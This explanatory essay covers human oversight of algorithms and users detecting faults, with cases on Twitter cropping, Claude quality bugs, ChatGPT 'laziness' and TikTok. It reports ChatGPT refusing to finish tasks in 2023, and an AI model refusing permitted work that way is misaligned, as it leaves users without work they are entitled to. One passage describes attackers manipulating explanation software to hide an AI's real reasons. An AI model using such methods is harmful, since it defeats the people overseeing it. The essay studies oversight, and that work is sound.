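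Working conditions can keep a capable person from overseeing an algorithm well. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selective approaches, such as working out where the AI was strong or weak and concentrating on the grades it was likely to get wrong. Participants who did this were developing a theory of the grader and using it to decide where to look. That is sensible when there is no time to check everything, but an overseer with a mistaken theory would look in the wrong places. We also can't infer how many errors an approach found from how participants felt about it.

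Faas and colleagues recommend interfaces that make the overseer's role clear, give insight into the AI's abilities and let overseers consult one another. The screeners in Allegheny already consulted one another on their own initiative. Giving them insight into the tool would be harder, because the county reasonably fears manipulation. For example, screeners choose the type of allegation, which is one of the tool's inputs, and knowing how much it counts would make it easier to get a desired score. The county could instead teach screeners what kinds of data the tool uses and which mistakes it is known to make, without revealing the exact weights.

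Some training proposals focus on an overseer's character more than their knowledge. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) describe three pilots of group exercises, held in 2024 with a company, a team of researchers and university students. Participants read about an AI application, noted its risks, listened to one another's answers and recommended safeguards. Such exercises may help people think about what could go wrong. The pilots assessed whether the method was practical and engaging, so they don't show that it helps anyone catch a faulty output.

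Even a well-trained overseer depends on accurate information. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines how attackers might target oversight by bribing or threatening overseers or blocking the data they need. Attackers can also manipulate the software that explains an AI system's decisions so that it hides the real reasons. An overseer who learned about the system from those explanations would hold a theory that the attacker had chosen.

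These frameworks weaken Green's argument but don't refute it. They make it plausible that people can oversee an algorithm under the right conditions, but Green objects that governments rely on oversight without checking that those conditions exist. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Green's objection also applies to Article 14 as long as a provider can comply just by making understanding possible.

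The last step in Green's argument, that oversight rules help faulty algorithms gain acceptance, is plausible but harder to test, because doing so would require comparing what agencies adopt with and without such a rule. If an agency would have bought the same software anyway, an imperfect overseer is better than none, as long as the agency doesn't skip other safeguards because it has one.

An agency can measure whether its overseers are effective by taking past cases with known outcomes, inserting wrong scores into some of them, and asking workers to decide them again as an exercise. It would need to count how many correct scores workers reject as well as how many wrong ones, because someone who rejects every score would catch all the wrong ones. If workers caught 30 of 50 wrong scores, the true rate at which they catch them could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 74%. The agency would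 still learn more from this imprecise estimate than from a signed statement that a human had reviewed each case. It could also ask workers afterwards why they had distrusted a score, to learn which of their theories about the tool led them to real faults.

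## Cases in which users' theories exposed a fault or misled the public

The call screeners in Allegheny County had a duty to question their tool. Most people who come across a faulty algorithm have no such duty and cannot stop it, but they can tell others what they saw. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "everyday auditing" for ordinary users noticing harmful behaviour in a system during normal use and trying to understand it.

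### How everyday auditing works

An everyday audit usually begins when someone happens to notice something odd. They tell other people, who propose explanations and test them. The company may then make a correction, though many audits stop before that. Shen and colleagues argue that even users who know nothing about the algorithm can find faults that professional tests miss. In one case they cite, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, but learned only after releasing it that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

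Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site converted their marks into an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Because guests knew what they had entered, anyone could repeat the test, and a researcher later confirmed the pattern. The case attracted little publicity, but Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

Business owners suspected that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They could see which of their own reviews had disappeared, but not how often advertisers lost reviews. Nobody ever proved the bias, but the owners' campaign attracted wide publicity and, according to Shen and colleagues, led to almost 700 lawsuits, which failed.

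### Twitter's cropped photographs

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's automatic preview cropped the picture to show only the user, who had lighter skin. The user swapped the two faces and posted the picture again, with the same result. Someone else placed photos of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When another user suggested that the software preferred McConnell's red tie, people swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared.

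Users tested the cropping software on pairs of faces and inferred that it was racially biased. They changed one thing at a time, which made their tests better than most, but each test used only one pair. The software could usually show only one face, so it would pick the lighter-skinned person in about half of all pairs even if skin colour made no difference, and people are more likely to share those pairs. One user therefore tested 92 pairs from a research collection of faces, but even that sample leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

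Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it, but examined it again after the complaints. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe the analysis, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarizes the results. Compared with an even split, the software favoured white people over Black people by 4%. The gap was 7% among women and 2% among men. If 4% means that the white person appeared in 54 of every 100 previews, detecting the difference reliably would take about

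(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.04² ≈ 1,200

pairs. Users were right about the direction of the bias, but it was much weaker than their examples suggested.

Twitter's tests gave less support to other complaints. Users had posted examples in which the software preferred men to women, but Twitter found an 8% difference in favour of women. Users had also noticed previews that showed women's bodies without their heads, including one in 2019 that cut off the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Twitter checked 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and in each group the software missed the head about three times, centring the crop instead on something like the number on a sports shirt. That is fair evidence against a frequent fault, but a fault that affects one picture in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

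The software predicted where people would look in a picture and centred the crop on the point with the highest score. Yee and colleagues found that choosing a single point can magnify small differences. If one face scores 0.81 and the other 0.80, the preview shows the first face and may leave out the second. This can happen without anyone intending it, but the newsletter writer Boykis describes an immediate rush to find somebody at Twitter to blame.

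By May 2021 Twitter's phone apps were showing photos of standard proportions in full and giving users an accurate preview before they posted. The company concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. The change also addressed the complaint that users had no say in how they appeared, which statistics could not settle.

### Complaints that Claude had got worse

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had deteriorated. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer's blog post, lists worse edits, lost context and contradictions. Some users accused Anthropic of weakening Claude deliberately to save money.

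The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) observed that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. When users made the same complaint about Claude 3 in April 2024, an Anthropic employee quoted by Willison (2024) replied that every server loaded the same model file, which did not change.

This time Anthropic found three bugs, which McAllister (2025) describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. Complaints returned in spring 2026, mainly about Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three further changes.

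| Began | What went wrong | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation |
| 25 August 2025 | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| 25 August 2025 | A software fault sometimes discarded the likeliest token | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |
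| 4 March 2026 | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium | Less intelligent work |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction told Claude to keep its text short | Worse code |

At the worst point in 2025, 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so one person could have repeated trouble while a colleague had none. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests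 to the wrong ones, and negative reports rose sharply, but the company did not immediately connect the two.

The users had detected a real fault, and in *Model output quality* (2025) Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot verify that, but the bugs account for symptoms, such as stray Thai characters, that a plan to save money would not obviously produce. The episode also exposed a weakness in the 2024 reply, because the software around a model can make its answers worse even when the model file stays the same.

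The decline in 2026 was real, but the most prominent evidence for it was poor. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* ("nerfing" is gamers' slang for weakening) reports that on 12 April the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its accuracy test. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) cites critics who replied that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that scores on the shared tasks had barely changed. By 12 April Anthropic had also reversed the March changes and had not yet made the April one, so the fall in the score was probably unrelated to the faults that programmers had noticed.

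Those who thought that Anthropic had acted deliberately were partly right. It chose the lower reasoning setting to reduce waiting times, although its own tests showed slightly worse results, and it told users about the change inside the product. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied any connection with a shortage of computing power and pointed out that users could change the setting themselves. Changing it would not have helped everyone. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, told one user in a forum reply that their sessions had been set to high effort all along, yet the replies in which Claude had invented details contained no reasoning.

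LeadDev quotes a technology executive who pointed out that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the full explanation. By then some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and some told Fortune (2026) that the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit". Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more broadly and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

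### The winter break theory

In late 2023 ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, giving shorter answers and refusing to finish tasks. Some suggested that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people slow down in December, and that it did the same because its system prompt contained the date.

The developer Rob Lynch tested this on GPT-4 Turbo (quoted in Willison, 2023). He sent the model the same programming task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A standard significance test gave a p-value below 0.0000003.

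Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that this test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo found no significant difference with a more suitable test. The objection about the distribution is fairly weak on its own, because with 477 answers in each group the test is reliable despite most departures from a bell shape. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that Arawjo failed to reproduce the result, which is a stronger objection if the sample was large enough. Lynch's figures imply that a repetition would need about 140 answers for each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference.

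Even if Lynch's result were reliable, it would not explain the complaints. Few people would notice an answer that was 5% shorter, and a slightly shorter answer is very different from a refusal. The experiment also used only one task, and tests of threats and tips have shown that a phrase's effect changes easily from one task to another.

Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* quotes OpenAI as saying that the change in ChatGPT's behavior was unintentional and that it was looking into a fix. James Zou, who co-authored research that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 getting worse at some tasks earlier that year, told CFO Dive that the reports of laziness resembled those changes. Users had probably noticed a real change, but the seasonal explanation remained unproven.

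### Missing views on TikTok

On 22 January 2026 a group of investors led by Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump, took over TikTok's American business. Within days, creators saw views collapse on videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Many concluded that the new owners were censoring them.

*Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, by Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues in Good Authority, compared these topics with others, using data on more than 100,000 videos. It found that mentions of the political keywords dropped on the morning of 25 January and recovered 24 hours later. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that views of posts about recipes and the Oscars also fell to almost nothing at the time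 of the data centre outage. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) reports that a bug displayed zero views on videos that people had watched, so some of the apparent loss of views was a display error.

The analysis makes large-scale censorship unlikely, but Guinaudeau and colleagues say that TikTok could have hidden a small number of posts without affecting the overall trend. They also could not study private messages, so they could not test users' claim that TikTok blocked the word "Epstein" there. TikTok told Michigan Public that it was still examining the cause. Ibrahim later found no evidence of moderate or large suppression in videos from April. By the time TikTok restored its service, California's governor and members of the European Parliament had called for investigations, and many users had downloaded rival apps.

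### Detecting a fault and diagnosing it

Users can detect a fault just by recognizing its symptoms and still be wrong about its cause. Several causes can look the same on a user's screen, and the company usually holds the evidence needed to tell them apart.

Faults are easier to detect when they can be counted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's staff and users noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI counted the words and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In a later model, such words were especially common in its responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". A decline in intelligence is much harder to count, so users who report one need to supply examples.

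A wrong diagnosis can lead to a false accusation, as it probably did against TikTok's new owners. It can also waste effort. Someone who believes in the winter break theory might add a May date to every prompt and never report the refusals. A Claude user who blamed heavy demand might start working at night, when a request could still go to a misconfigured server.

Dismissing a complaint can also leave a real fault uncorrected. The risk is greatest when users combine what they observed and why they think it happened into a single claim, because a company can then truthfully reject the explanation and leave the impression that nothing is wrong, as in the dispute over shadowbanning that Cotter describes. Companies can reduce this risk by investigating the reported problem even when they reject the explanation.

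Users can help by reporting what they asked, what they received and when. Anthropic credited the 2026 fixes to people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. The diagnosis still matters when choosing a remedy, because engineers can fix a bug, but deliberate political censorship would be a matter for regulators and the courts.

### Asking people to look for faults

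The people in these cases came across a fault while doing something else. *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when researchers ask people to search for one. In the study, 254 people in the United States used a tool for questioning a chatbot and flagging problematic or unfair answers. They held 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday lives.

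Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Their trust in the chatbot rose overall, whether or not they had detected a problem, and those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that participants treated the answers as deliberate and reasoned rather than generated from probabilities, and judged the chatbot by surface cues such as its usefulness. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* adds that many took a failed attempt to break the chatbot as proof that it was reliable. For example, a user might check that it refuses to explain how to build a bomb but overlook a subtle social bias.

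A short search can't justify much extra confidence. Participants averaged about two conversations each. If a fault appears in one conversation in 50, the chance that it appears in neither of two conversations is 0.98², or about 96%. Someone would need about 150 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming they recognized it.

Greater trust may have been justified for some people. Someone who expected glaring faults and found none had learned something, and even someone who found a fault may have expected worse. But inviting people to test a chatbot could also advertise it, especially if the company reports how many people tried to break it but not how hard they tried.

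Twitter's users did better partly because thousands of them looked at the same fault and built on one another's tests. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* describes research on bringing users into audits, which could let people work together in this way from the start.

### The complaints that nobody recorded

Successful audits are also easier to find than unsuccessful ones. Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases, then searched news and social media for more, using words such as "bias" and "harm". They ended up with 15 cases and say the list is not comprehensive. A user who suspected a fault, tested for it and found nothing would rarely have made the news. Twenty confirmed complaints could come from a total of 25 or 2,000, so such cases can show that users sometimes detect faults, but not how often a complaint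 is right.

These cases also leave out faults that no user noticed, so they cannot show what share of faults users catch. Companies choose which investigations to publish, and Anthropic had more reason to explain a decline that thousands of paying customers had noticed than one nobody had noticed.

A company could measure how well users detect faults after an incident like the one in August 2025. It could use its records to identify the users who had received misdirected answers, then compare how often they and other users complained. Suppose 6% of the affected users and 4% of the others reported worse answers. Complaints would then provide some evidence of the fault, but most affected users would not have complained, and a single complaint would be weak evidence that the person making it had been affected.
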